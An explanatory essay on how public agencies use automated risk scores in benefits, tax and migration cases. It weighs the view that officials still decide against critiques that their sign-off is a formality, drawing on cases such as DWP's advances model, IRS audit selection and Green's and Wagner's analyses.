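# Automated risk scoring in public benefits, tax and migration decisions, and the officials who sign off on them

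## How a risk score reaches an official, and what the official signs

Public agencies that pay benefits, collect taxes or control migration handle far more cases than their staff can examine individually, so many use a computer to sort the cases first. The computer checks each person's data against rules or calculates a risk score, which is a number or category that estimates how likely the case is to involve an error, fraud, a person who will abscond or another outcome the agency wants to prevent. Some cases then go through quickly and others get a closer check. In some systems the computer also recommends a specific action, which an official can accept or reject. Sign-off is the step after this sorting in which an official makes the outcome formal.

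Governments generally say the official decides and the score only helps to organise the work, while critics say the official mostly endorses what the system proposed. This disagreement is hard to follow without knowing where in the process the official comes in and what exactly he or she approves.

### One claim, from the form to the appeal

Joan Pryce, an invented applicant, works part-time in a school kitchen and applies to her city for help with the rent. She fills in an online form with her earnings, her rent and the names of the people who live with her. The city's computer adds her wages from the tax office and her address record from the population register. Such exchanges are routine in some countries. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) describes how the Dutch child benefit agency receives the record of a birth from the municipality and prepares the application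 by computer, so that in a standard case the parents only have to check it.

The computer then scores Joan's claim. The register still lists a second adult at her address, her hours vary from month to month, and she has moved twice in three years. Claims with these features have often turned out to contain mistakes, and hers scores 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1.

That number affects a claim only once the city sets a threshold, the score at or above which it treats a claim as high risk. Suppose 4,000 claims arrive in a month and the city has enough staff to check 200. It ranks the claims by score and takes the top 200. The lowest score among them is 0.65, so that becomes the threshold, and the city flags Joan's claim. If half the staff left, the city could check only 100 claims, and the threshold might rise to 0.78. Joan's claim, with the same score, would then go straight to payment.

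Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, put this cutoff into a formula. They consider an agency that sorts people into ranked bands and serves the bands in order until its budget of *B* places runs out. Everyone in the bands above that point gets a place and everyone below it gets none. Within the band where the budget runs out, they assume that everyone has the same chance:

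chance = (*B* − number of people in higher bands) ÷ number of people in this band

If Joan's city used bands, with 150 claims in the top band and 400 in the next, its 200 checks would cover the whole top band and leave 50 for the second, where each claimant would have a one in eight chance of a check. Moon and Guha write mainly about scarce help, such as housing for homeless people, where a high rank is an advantage. The same arithmetic applies to fraud control, where investigators' time is scarce and a high rank is a burden.

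The official who later opens the case may have no say over the threshold. Under a 2006 manual of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency, national headquarters set a minimum score each year for returns entering one of the agency's pools of possible audits.

Joan's flagged claim waits in a queue. When an official opens it, the screen shows her form, the flag and perhaps a reason for it. The official writes to ask about the second adult. Joan answers that her sister moved out in the spring, and encloses the sister's new tenancy agreement. The official can now pay the claim in full, reduce it or refuse it, and signs by pressing a button under a personal login. The system produces a letter in the city's name. If Joan disagrees, she can ask the city to look again, and can then usually go to a court or tribunal. Dutch law makes the first step compulsory, as Bovens and Zouridis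 (2002) note in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, and a claimant there can go to court without a lawyer.

If the sister really had moved out, Joan's claim was a false positive, meaning the system flagged it although nothing was wrong with it. An official who pays the claim in full despite a high score or a recommendation to refuse is making what is called an override.

Even a fairly good score produces many false positives, because most claims are correct. Suppose 200 of the 4,000 claims, or 5 percent, contain an error, and the city flags 200 claims, 60 of which are faulty. Then 30 percent of the flagged claims contain an error, six times the rate among all claims. But the city has also flagged 140 people whose claims were correct and paid 140 faulty claims without a check. A lower threshold would catch more of the faulty claims, but it would also mean more checks and more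 people like Joan in the queue.

### Hand-written rules and trained models

There are two main ways to produce a flag. One is to use hand-written rules. Staff write down in advance, as conditions, what looks suspicious, for example that a claim needs a check if the rent on the form differs from the rent the landlord declared. The output is a hit or no hit. Because each hit comes from a particular rule, the agency can show the official which one, and the official knows where to start. The matching programmes in the IRS's *Document Matching, Analysis & Case Selection* work this way. A computer compares taxpayers' returns with what others have reported to the agency about them. The Dutch tax administration has also used rules on a large scale. According to Zouridis and colleagues, its computers decide about 90 percent of some 11 million returns a year, and fraud risk rules pick out the rest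 for an official.

With a trained model, nobody writes the condition. Data scientists collect past cases in which investigators have already recorded a result, and an algorithm works out which characteristics went together with fraud or error. The output is a number. In the simplest version the number is a weighted sum, which is how the IRS (2015) describes its long-standing score for choosing audits, the Discriminant Function or DIF:

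score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

Each *x* is a characteristic of the return, such as the size of a deduction, and each *w* is the weight the formula gives it. The higher the total, the more likely an audit is to change the tax bill significantly. Newer models can be much more complicated. Lighthouse Reports obtained and tested Rotterdam's welfare model, which used 500 small decision trees to turn 315 inputs into a score between 0 and 1 (*Methodology*).

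An official who sees a score of 0.71 from a trained model can gather that Joan's claim resembles earlier claims that went wrong, but not which line of her form to check, unless the designers have added an explanation. Trained models also learn only from the cases that somebody decided to investigate. If investigators spent years looking mainly at one kind of claimant, the training data will contain mostly that kind of claimant's mistakes. Rules are limited in a different way, because they catch only the problems their writers thought of.

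Agencies can use both data matching and trained models to flag claims. Currie and Spring (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK*, used 51 freedom of information requests to piece together the methods of the Department for Work and Pensions, the UK benefits department. They found that the department matches claimants' records against data from other bodies and scores some claims with trained models. They also found that a claim flagged by either method goes to at least one caseworker.

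### Four acts called human review

Agencies use the phrase "human review" for at least four different acts, and mistakes in these acts have different consequences. A reader told that "a caseworker reviews every flagged claim" therefore doesn't know what the caseworker is being asked to do.

**Choosing a case for investigation.** In US tax audits, cases are chosen by a classifier, an experienced examiner who sees returns before any auditor does. Under the IRS's *Case Building, Classification, Storage and Delivery* (2026), returns with a DIF score are classified in order from the highest score down. The classifier must review the whole return, then select it for audit or accept it as filed, with the reason recorded either way. Someone else must carry out the audit. Managers review the classifiers' choices. The manual also provides that an automated tool should replace the human classifier "when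 appropriate".

A taxpayer whom the classifier selects has to find records and answer questions but owes nothing extra yet, and the audit may end with no change. In benefits, selection can cause hardship much sooner. Currie and Spring report that the UK department suspended some people's payments while a team reviewed their claims. A member of parliament who asked for the running total in 2022 learned that the department had suspended 177,638 claims and reinstated 7,221 of them. Selection for review can therefore stop a person's income before anyone has reached a finding, though we can't tell from these figures how many of the suspended claims were correct.

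**Accepting a proposed action.** Here the computer proposes a decision and the official accepts or rejects it. Bovens and Zouridis write that by the early 1980s, the officers who awarded Dutch student grants could do little more than this. The officers remained formally responsible for assessing each application, but in practice they "merely pressed a button". Accepting the proposal settled how much money the student would get. No investigation followed that might reveal a mistake, so it was up to the student to notice it and object.

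**Deciding a flagged case on its file.** Here the official receives a flag and a file and has to decide the case. The European Union plans to work this way with visitors who do not need a visa. Its European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) would screen people from 59 countries for security, illegal immigration and public health risks, according to *ETIAS/EES*, a page by the EU's border agency, Frontex. According to *Europe's uncertain plans for rolling out the automated border system ETIAS*, by the civil liberties monitoring group Statewatch, a computer would check each application against several databases, a profiling tool and a watchlist. Any hit would go to an office in one of the member states, where an official would approve or refuse the journey. A wrong decision either keeps someone from travelling or may let in a person the screening was meant to find. The system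 is not yet running. Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026) reported in August that the EU had postponed it without a new date, and Corry (2026), in *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites*, still had no launch date to report in October.

**Countersigning a colleague's decision.** This is the oldest of the four and does not need a computer. Dutch municipal welfare offices, for instance, used to have a member of the legal staff check that caseworkers' decisions were lawful before issuing them. The person who countersigns has usually not worked on the case and is only checking a colleague's judgment.

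Section 6751(b) of the US tax code, which Congress added in 1998, requires the immediate supervisor of the employee who decides on a penalty, or a designated higher official, to approve it personally and in writing. The Federal Register attributes the rule to a Senate committee's concern that employees sometimes imposed penalties without a supervisor's approval. The committee wanted penalties imposed only where they were appropriate. Final regulations from the IRS (2024) took effect in December of that year. Under the current text, which CustomsMobile reproduces, the approval can be any writing that shows the supervisor's assent, including an electronic one, and it needs no signature or set wording.

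The same section has an exception for penalties "automatically calculated through electronic means". The National Taxpayer Advocate's *2025 Purple Book* (2024), a set of proposals to Congress from the office that advocates for taxpayers within the IRS, explains that this generally covers penalties proposed by a computer program with no human involvement. A negligence penalty therefore needs a supervisor's approval if an employee proposes it, but not if a program does. The Advocate accepts this for mechanical penalties, such as the one for failing to file a return, but not for negligence, which depends on whether the taxpayer made a reasonable attempt to comply with the law.

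What counts as an override also depends on the act. A classifier overrides the score by leaving a high-scoring return alone. The student-grant officer did it by rejecting the computer's proposal, and an ETIAS official would do it by approving a traveller despite a hit. A supervisor who turns down a penalty may be overruling the colleague rather than the computer. Two agencies that each report overrides in 10 percent of cases could therefore be describing quite different behaviour.

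### Officials' discretion before and after the computer

Long before risk scores, scholars worried about the opposite problem, that officials at the counter had too much freedom. The classic account, *Street-Level Bureaucracy* by the political scientist Michael Lipsky (1980), covers teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal with the public directly and have wide discretion over what people get. His main claim is that their decisions, added together, become the policy. A legislature may set the rules for welfare, but a claimant experiences them as the caseworker applies them.

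Lipsky gives several reasons why this discretion is hard to remove. Some situations are too complicated for a set of instructions, and some call for a response to the particular person. Discretion also gives workers self-respect and leads clients to believe that the worker can help them. Adding rules does not necessarily reduce discretion. The rules of most welfare departments were so long, and changed so often, that staff could follow only the basic ones and had to pick among the rest.

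Lipsky did not assume that officials used their freedom well. They had too many cases and too little time, so they invented shortcuts, sorted people into types and treated them accordingly. In his account, these routines were fair at best and turned into favouritism and stereotyping at worst. Even so, he wrote that society was not ready to leave decisions about people to machines. His account of these routines matters when comparing a scored system with what came before it, because the earlier caseworker was often sorting claimants too, by unwritten rules.

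Officials' decisions on Dutch student grants could be arbitrary. Bovens and Zouridis report that in the early decades, officials might award a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car concluded that the student could pay for his own education. They point out that a computer has no such view of how an applicant travelled.

Agencies automated partly for consistency and partly because of the staff shortage that Lipsky had described. Zouridis and colleagues observe that no tax authority has nearly enough people to check every return fully, so it must choose which ones to check. The IRS manual gives a similar reason for its selection process, the efficient use of "finite examination staffing". Agencies also wanted to reduce losses to fraud. The UK benefits department has matched data since at least 2010, according to Currie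 and Spring, in the hope of recovering billions of pounds, and added trained models in 2022.

Bovens and Zouridis examined how computers changed who exercises discretion in public agencies, and they distinguish three stages. In a street-level bureaucracy, the caseworker decides and the computer at most stores data. In a screen-level bureaucracy, the caseworker works at a screen and the software does much of the assessment. In a system-level bureaucracy, the software handles ordinary cases from start to finish, and most of the remaining staff build the system, manage it or answer questions and complaints. The Dutch student-grant agency passed through all three. After a new law in 1986, its employees typed application forms into the computer, which made the decision, and a person assessed an application only if the student objected. Ten years later, the agency was moving towards having students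 enter the data themselves.

On this account, discretion had moved to the people who design the system. Somebody has to decide what a vague word in the law means before a computer can apply it, and that choice governs every case. Bovens and Zouridis mention the rules on students' travel expenses, where an administrative court later rejected the reading that the designers had built into the software. A caseworker who misreads a rule affects his or her own clients, but the designers' reading was in the system that handled everyone's grant.

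The argument was limited to large agencies that make routine decisions under detailed laws, and did not cover policing or teaching. Later research has confirmed it only in part. Zouridis and colleagues cite a study of inspectors who found ways to protect their discretion after new technology had narrowed it. They also cite Jorna and Wagenaar, who concluded that discretion in such agencies remained but had become hidden. For instance, an official who cannot change the computer's answer may still choose how to enter the facts.

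The two groups can also control different parts of the decision at the same time. When Zouridis and colleagues wrote, Dutch tax officials still assessed many small and medium-sized businesses and had real discretion over the result, but an algorithm determined which businesses they saw.

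## The view that the official decides and the score only orders the work

Agencies that defend risk scores describe a division of labour like the one between the algorithm and the officials in the Dutch tax administration. On this view the score puts the work in order, and a person still makes each decision that could harm a claimant, taxpayer or migrant. The argument runs as follows:

1. The agency does not have the staff to examine every case.
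2. It therefore has to choose which cases to examine, or which to examine first.
3. A tested score makes this choice better than chance or an official's hunch.
4. The official who receives the case sees the file and can refuse to act on the score.
5. The decision therefore remains a human one.

If its officials rarely open the case file, an agency could be right about its workload and statistics but still wrong to conclude that the official decides and the score only orders the work.

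### Why agencies score cases

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has explained this reasoning in detail for its advances, which are early payments to people who need money before their first payment of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. It paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), which assesses whether the scoring model treats claimants fairly, considers two alternatives to scoring. DWP rules out the first, which is to do nothing about fraud. The second, demanding evidence from everyone before paying, would take up staff time and create extra steps for honest claimants. Scoring lets DWP concentrate on the riskiest requests. When staff approve one of these after a check, the claimant typically waits one day longer than others do.

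According to the department's transparency record for the model, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, all claimants once had to attend a face-to-face appointment, where staff verified their circumstances before paying an advance. The first premise is therefore about cost and delay, which a government could decide to accept.

An agency that won't check everyone needs some way to order its cases, such as by date of arrival or by each official's choice. In a freedom of information dispute before the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the Home Office, the UK interior ministry, said that staff consider the same factors whether they use its computer tool or work by hand. According to the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), the tool was meant to save them from "searching for the next suitable action".

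DWP tests whether its model does better than chance by having staff examine a random sample of requests, including some that the model rated low risk. In 2024–25, they found fraud 2.9 times as often among the high-risk requests as in this sample. The model clearly beats random selection but, as in Joan Pryce's city, most of its flags could still be false positives. Whether they are depends on how common fraud is. If staff found fraud in 2 percent of the sample, they would find it in about 6 percent of the high-risk requests, and if they found it in 20 percent of the sample, they would find it in 58 percent of the high-risk requests.

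The direct savings have been small. In a letter to members of parliament, the DWP's most senior official put them at less than £5 million over three years (Schofield, 2025, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). They came from about 7,000 high-risk requests that staff rejected after a review.

DWP compared its model with a random sample, so the test doesn't show that the model beats an experienced official's hunch. To argue that it does, defenders rely on a long line of research on prediction. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein writes in *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (Blog of the APA, 2023) that statistical formulas often predict better than experts who judge each case for themselves. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes a similar finding in child protection, where agencies have been moving from unaided judgment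 to statistical tools that predicted risk better. This makes it plausible that a good score would beat a hunch in a benefits office too, but an agency that wants to claim this for its own score would have to test it against its own staff.

### The official's part, as agencies describe it

The Home Office tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, recommends which case staff should deal with next and what action to consider, and a member of staff accepts or rejects each recommendation. The Home Office said that "the final decision always rests with the caseworker". It told the ICO that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and that "there are no targets on levels of accept and rejects". Someone still has to enter an accepted action in the main casework system for it to be carried out. The tool does not recommend whether to grant an application or bail.

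The Commissioner accepted this account, but the dispute was about whether the Home Office could keep parts of its documents secret, and the Commissioner relied on the department's explanations and user guides. A user guide can show that staff may reject a recommendation, but not how often they do so or in which cases. The Commissioner also let the Home Office withhold the disputed parts, so outsiders cannot read the full guides.

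DWP takes the same position as the Home Office. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* quotes a spokesperson as saying, "Real people always make the final call." This applies to requests that the model flags. The computer can approve other requests automatically, but then the claimant gets the money.

In October 2026, a member of parliament asked DWP how many claims its AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, and what proportion investigators had upheld. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the department answered that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". It gave no figures. The word "directly" matters because the advances model does refer high-risk requests to an employee, who decides whether to pay. The answer is consistent with the department's other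 statements only if this check does not count as a fraud investigation. A defender would find that distinction reasonable, because sending a request to an employee is not yet an accusation.

At least one outside body has accepted DWP's assurances. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, looked into concerns that the advances model discriminated by nationality. It took no further action after a site visit, as it explains in *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026). It could not publish the details because some of the information was classified.

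Tax and migration agencies elsewhere use similar language. A Treasury minister wrote that all the AI tools at HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, keep a "human in the loop", according to Parallel Parliament's *Revenue and Customs* (2025). The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *Artificial intelligence in automated decision making in tax administration* (2024) likewise treats HMRC's officers as the primary decision-makers even when technology helps them, and contrasts this with a system that decides with no human involvement.

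US Immigration and Customs Enforcement scores migrants it supervises outside detention from 1 to 5 for their risk of absconding. In a letter reported by Fortune (2024), Eric Hysen, the chief AI officer of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), wrote that the score "does not make decisions on detention, deportation, or surveillance". According to DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* (2025), officers may consider it along with many other factors when they review how closely to supervise someone. The department acknowledges there that a wrong score could lead to stricter requirements if officers relied on it as a primary factor. Its safeguard is that officers treat the score as only one factor among many, but critics doubt that they do.

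### Officials who disagree with each other

Defenders also point to the flaws of deciding without a score. Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, argue that we should compare algorithms with human decision-making as it is, including fatigue, poor memory and prejudice, rather than with perfection. Different officials treat similar people differently. Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm?*, calls this unwanted variation "noise" and argues that algorithms eliminate it. Haim and Vaithianathan add that letting an outcome depend on the assigned official's inclinations undermines a basic idea of legality.

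US asylum cases show some of the widest gaps between judges. In San Francisco, one immigration judge granted asylum in 4.8 percent of cases and another in 97.1 percent, according to *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025), which covers about six years of decisions. It was published by TRAC, a research project that compiles statistics on each judge. These are raw rates, and judges do not all hear the same mix of cases. Some may see more people who are in detention or have no lawyer.

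*Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents* (2026) reviews earlier figures that partly deal with this problem by comparing judges in the same court who heard applicants of the same nationality. In Miami, 23 judges each heard at least 50 Colombian applicants, and their grant rates ranged from 5 to 88 percent. Leaving out the judges with the highest and lowest rates reduces the gap from 83 percentage points to 71. For Chinese applicants in Los Angeles, doing the same reduces the gap from 72 points to 50, so a couple of unusual judges explain part of the difference but not most of it.

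The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, used statistical controls to estimate how much an average applicant's chance of asylum would have varied between courts from 2007 to 2014. The estimated gap was 29 percentage points for people who applied on their own initiative and 38 points for those who applied as a defence against deportation.

Decisions on disability benefits show a similar spread. Claimants turned down by the US Social Security Administration (SSA) can eventually appeal to an administrative law judge. In the 2023 fiscal year these judges allowed 57 percent of claims on average, but individual judges' rates ranged from 6 to 95 percent, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Administrative Law Judges with the Highest and Lowest Allowance Rates* (2025). In one office, one judge allowed 91 percent of claims and another allowed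 21 percent. GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2017) adjusted for differences between claimants, judges and offices and still estimated that a typical claimant's chance of being allowed benefits could vary by as much as 46 percentage points, depending on the judge.

A better test is to have several experts assess the same person. Kunz, von Allmen and colleagues (2019) did this in *The reproducibility of psychiatric evaluations of work disability*, with psychiatrists in Switzerland who judge how much disability claimants can still work. Psychiatrists interviewed 55 claimants on video, three colleagues watched each recording, and all of them rated the claimant independently (described in a later analysis of the data, *The reproducibility of structured functional assessments in a social security setting*). According to *Functional Interviewing Was Associated With Improved Agreement Among Expert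 Psychiatrists*, agreement was low even though the psychiatrists had trained in a common way of interviewing.

These studies make a strong case that the result can depend on who gets the file, but they do not show that every difference is a mistake. SSA's Appeals Council reviewed decisions by the 24 disability judges with the most extreme rates and, for most of those judges, agreed with more than 70 percent of the decisions. The council asks whether substantial evidence supports a decision and whether the judge made a serious legal error, so two judges could reach opposite results on the same evidence and both decisions could pass review. This disadvantages claimants who get the stricter judge. It is also a problem for anyone building a score, because past decisions on such cases contain no single right answer for a model to learn.

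More uniform decisions are not necessarily more accurate either. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) reports that US immigration judges denied 94 percent of asylum cases in June 2026, after the Trump administration had replaced much of the bench. With so few grants, most judges' results are probably much closer together than the San Francisco figures were, but that alone doesn't show whether the judges now make fewer mistakes. A score can also be uniformly wrong, and Sunstein himself warns that algorithms can perpetuate discrimination in their data.

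Agencies also have other ways to reduce inconsistency. The Swiss psychiatrists agreed with each other more when their interviews covered more topics related to work, and Haim and Vaithianathan mention training, peer review and monitoring.

The defence's claims that scores make outcomes more uniform and that officials still decide are also in tension. A score makes outcomes more uniform only if officials follow it, but if they almost never depart from it, it is harder to maintain that they decide. A score that only selects cases for a check does not reduce differences between the officials who then decide them.

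### Why defenders see agreement as a sign of accuracy

Suppose officials accept 86 percent of a tool's recommendations. A critic may suspect that they are not really looking. A defender can reply that careful officials would also agree with a good tool most of the time. Say the tool is right in 90 percent of cases and an official who studies each file independently is right in 95 percent. If there are only two possible answers, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

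agreement = (0.90 × 0.95) + (0.10 × 0.05) = 0.86

We should therefore expect the tool and the official to agree often if both are doing well, since frequent disagreement would mean that at least one of them was making many mistakes.

DWP's own measure of accuracy follows this logic. It counts a high-risk request as a correct referral if an official then refuses to pay it:

share of correct referrals = high-risk requests refused ÷ all high-risk requests

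The measure works only if the official reaches a separate judgment. If officials refused requests because the model had flagged them, the model would look accurate whether or not there was any fraud.

DWP staff can't simply copy the model's score, because they do not see the risk rating or know that the model sent the request, and the department mixes in randomly chosen requests. They can still be wrong about fraud. Their decisions also departed from the model's pattern for some groups. The model flagged claimants aged 55 to 65 at 2.8 times the rate for those aged 35 to 44, yet officials refused flagged requests from the older group at only 0.58 times the rate for the younger group. The department took this as a sign that the model was working less well for some ages and decided to retrain it. When officials can see the recommendation, as Home Office staff can, their agreement with it is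 harder to interpret.

### What the view has to show

The view is right only if officials can disagree with the system and do so when it is wrong. They need enough information, time and authority, and they must not suffer for disagreeing. The absence of targets at the Home Office is some evidence that its staff can disagree. Haim and Vaithianathan found that a child protection score had only modest effects on decisions, which suggests that staff kept their discretion. But staff who use their discretion may still reject correct recommendations.

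The override rate can't show whether an official reviews cases carefully. In the example above, the tool makes 10 mistakes in 100 cases. The careful official rejects 14 recommendations, including nine or ten of the mistakes. An official who rejected 14 at random would have the same override rate but would catch only one or two. To tell these officials apart, an agency has to establish the facts in a sample of cases without relying on the score or the official who signed.

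## The view that the signature is a formality

Critics accept that officials can usually reject the system's recommendations, but doubt that this protects the people whose cases they sign. They argue that officials seldom correct the system's mistakes, and that their signatures make the system look safer than it is and leave officials to take the blame when it fails.

### Green's two criticisms of oversight policies

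Green (2021) sets out the most developed version of this case in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Green examined 41 documents, including laws, bills and official guidance, that call for human oversight of public-sector algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, meaning decisions with serious effects in which no person plays a real part. Fourteen emphasise that staff keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input.

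All these policies are based on the premise that a government may use a risky algorithm in serious decisions if a person oversees it. This makes sense only if that person can recognise when the algorithm is wrong. Green's first criticism is that people cannot do so reliably.

Restrictions on solely automated decisions have the least effect, because a person already makes the final decision in most high-stakes uses. Where nobody does, an agency can avoid the restriction, at least as it is literally worded, by adding someone who approves whatever the computer produces.

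Giving officials discretion does not solve the problem either. People tend to accept a computer's output without enough checking, which researchers call automation bias, and they also reject outputs that are correct. Green cites a study of police in London who judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. In several parts of the United States, by contrast, judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial. Judges were also often harsher towards Black defendants than white defendants with the same risk score.

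Policies that call for meaningful input generally require officials to understand the algorithm, weigh all the relevant information and have the authority to override the algorithm. Green answers that judges already have this authority and often use it badly. Explanations can make people trust a wrong output more, and training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

An agency usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to find its mistakes. Green argues that finding those mistakes is harder than making the prediction oneself.

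The criticism is about reliability, and Green acknowledges an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an evaluation found that child welfare staff overrode many of a risk tool's errors. Green's field evidence comes mainly from policing and criminal courts, so it may not apply to a benefits official who can ask a claimant for a document. The judges' role was not a formality either, since their overrides changed what happened to defendants. How often they were wrong to override is also debatable because, as Green notes, a pretrial risk score leaves out some of what a judge has to consider.

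Green's second criticism follows from the first. If oversight does not work, requiring it makes a flawed tool acceptable without fixing it. Green's main example is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's 2016 ruling in the case of a defendant named Loomis. The court had doubts about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, but let judges consider the score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction here, because a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to use one that may not change any.

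In the ruling, one court relied on human discretion to settle its doubts about a tool, but it is harder to show that this happens generally. The 41 documents show that governments attach oversight to algorithms, but not that they would have rejected the algorithms without it. Green would keep the official, but proposes that agencies justify each algorithm in public and obtain approval before using it.

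### Who takes the blame

Green also argues that oversight policies move responsibility from the people who chose a tool to the people who operate it. Detroit police arrested a Black man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators, and the chief said that the detective and the commanding officer had since faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible than the officers, because they decided that the police would use the system.

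*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) named this pattern. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person who had only limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where operators misread the situation and shut off emergency pumps. The control room had no direct indicator for the water level in a crucial tank, and managers had ignored repeated trouble with the plant's filters, but journalists blamed human error. In another case, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Federal investigators later reported that the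 software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's automatic braking was off, although they also cited the driver's failure to brake.

In a public agency, the equivalent would be a caseworker who has to answer for a wrong decision but had no say over the model, the threshold or the caseload. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) describes people in this position as open to punishment but without discretion. Some people who work against fraud also think it is a mistake to blame the individual. In *Bias in the Loop*, Ugale (2026), who heads a US non-profit that promotes integrity in public spending, treats over-reliance on risk scores as a predictable result of deciding under pressure, and as something agencies should plan for when they design a system.

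Elish limits the idea to public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and does not extend it to legal liability. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The operators had almost no way of knowing about the fault, and the press blamed the computer. Elish observes that moral crumple zones tend to form just after a highly publicised accident, whereas the Therac-25 overdoses became public nearly two years after the first one. Mistakes in benefits decisions often emerge slowly too, so a caseworker may be less likely than a safety driver to be publicly blamed for a failure.

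Elish's idea has some experimental support. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), people who judged a team of one human and one AI system shifted responsibility onto the human, even though one might expect people to blame a distrusted machine more readily. This is evidence of how observers assign blame, but not of whom agencies discipline.

People can also obscure their own responsibility by handing an action to a technology, which Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) call "agency laundering". An agency could in principle shift responsibility to both the technology and the official, by telling a claimant who complains that the score is objective and telling a critic of the score that the official has discretion. Green reports something close to this in Austria, where the public employment service praised the precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support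 job seekers get, but called it a mere "second opinion" when people objected.

### Wagner's tests for quasi-automation

*Liable, but Not in Control?* (Wagner, 2019) uses the term "quasi-automation" for a system that is fully automated except that a person rubber-stamps the results. Many legal safeguards apply only when no person is involved, so an agency or company can avoid them by adding a person to approve the results.

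Wagner's example from government is the search of airline passengers at a border. Software uses booking records and social media data to estimate how likely each traveller is to belong to a group of criminals. In theory, officers can ignore the result, but Wagner argues that they search whomever the software picks out, partly because each search also tests the software's predictions. The officers, but not the developers, are personally liable for mistakes.

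The evidence for this example is thin. Wagner relies partly on conversations with people who know the field. He also cites a figure from the border agency Frontex that a guard has 12 seconds on average to decide whether a traveller is legitimate, but that figure is for ordinary border checks, not the review of a computer's suggestion.

The seven tests that Wagner proposes are more useful here:

| What to examine | What suggests quasi-automation |
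|---|---|
| Time | The official has little time for the task. |
| Qualifications | The official lacks the training or experience to do it. |
| Liability | The official carries much of the legal liability if the system fails. |
| Support | The official gets little psychological or other help with demanding work. |
| Adaptation | The official has to adapt to the system, which nobody designed around the official's needs. |
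| Information | The official cannot see everything relevant to the decision. |
| Agency | The official lacks the authority to change the outcome, or hardly ever does so. |

Wagner does not say how little time is too little, or how many of the tests a system has to fail. When the tool is good, rare disagreement is a poor sign of quasi-automation, because a careful official would usually agree with the tool. Green also objects to counting overrides, arguing that an agency should improve or drop a tool that needs many of them.

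The information test can also mislead, because an agency may hide the score from its staff so that they judge for themselves, as the UK benefits department's handling of advances shows.

### Three claims that need separate answers

People who call a signature a formality may mean that officials do not look at the case, that they look but cannot judge it, or that they judge it but are not free to act on their judgment. Hiring more staff might help officials who have no time to look, but it would not help those whose managers discourage overrides.

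Suppose first that officials sign without opening the file, as the Dutch student-grant officers effectively did when they pressed a button. Defenders can reply that officials approved decisions superficially before there were computers, and that a supervisor countersigning colleagues' decisions can also leave them unread. The caseworkers Lipsky describes came to see their routines and stereotypes as a necessary part of the job. It is therefore unfair to compare a scored system with an office in which everyone read every page. But this reply does not show that officials read the files now, and a fault in a model can affect every claim, while a careless caseworker affects only the claims he or she handles.

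Green's evidence mostly addresses the claim that officials look but cannot judge. An official may read the whole file and still be unable to tell whether a score of 0.71 is too high. The score can also change how the official reads the file. According to *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026), a person can remain responsible for the final decision while the system redirects their attention and confidence. Green cites experiments in which people who saw a risk assessment gave risk more weight relative to other considerations.

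Defenders can answer that the official often does not need to judge the score. In Joan Pryce's case, the official only has to find out whether her sister moved out, and a tenancy agreement helps settle that. This is a good answer when the official can check a present fact. It is much weaker when the score predicts behaviour, such as whether a migrant will abscond, because no document in the file can show what the person will do.

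Finally, officials may reach their own view and still find it hard to act on it. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines a Dutch city whose caseworkers use a rule-based tool to assess eligibility for welfare. According to the city's public register of algorithms, the caseworker has the final say. A participant from a civil society organisation pointed out that the register could not show the conditions behind that statement. For example, caseworkers might be short of time, or might have to write a justification for quality staff whenever they depart from the tool. De Troya and colleagues call the city's assurance "comforting but shaky". The study had eight participants, none of them caseworkers, so it identifies a possible pressure but does not establish that caseworkers gave in to it.

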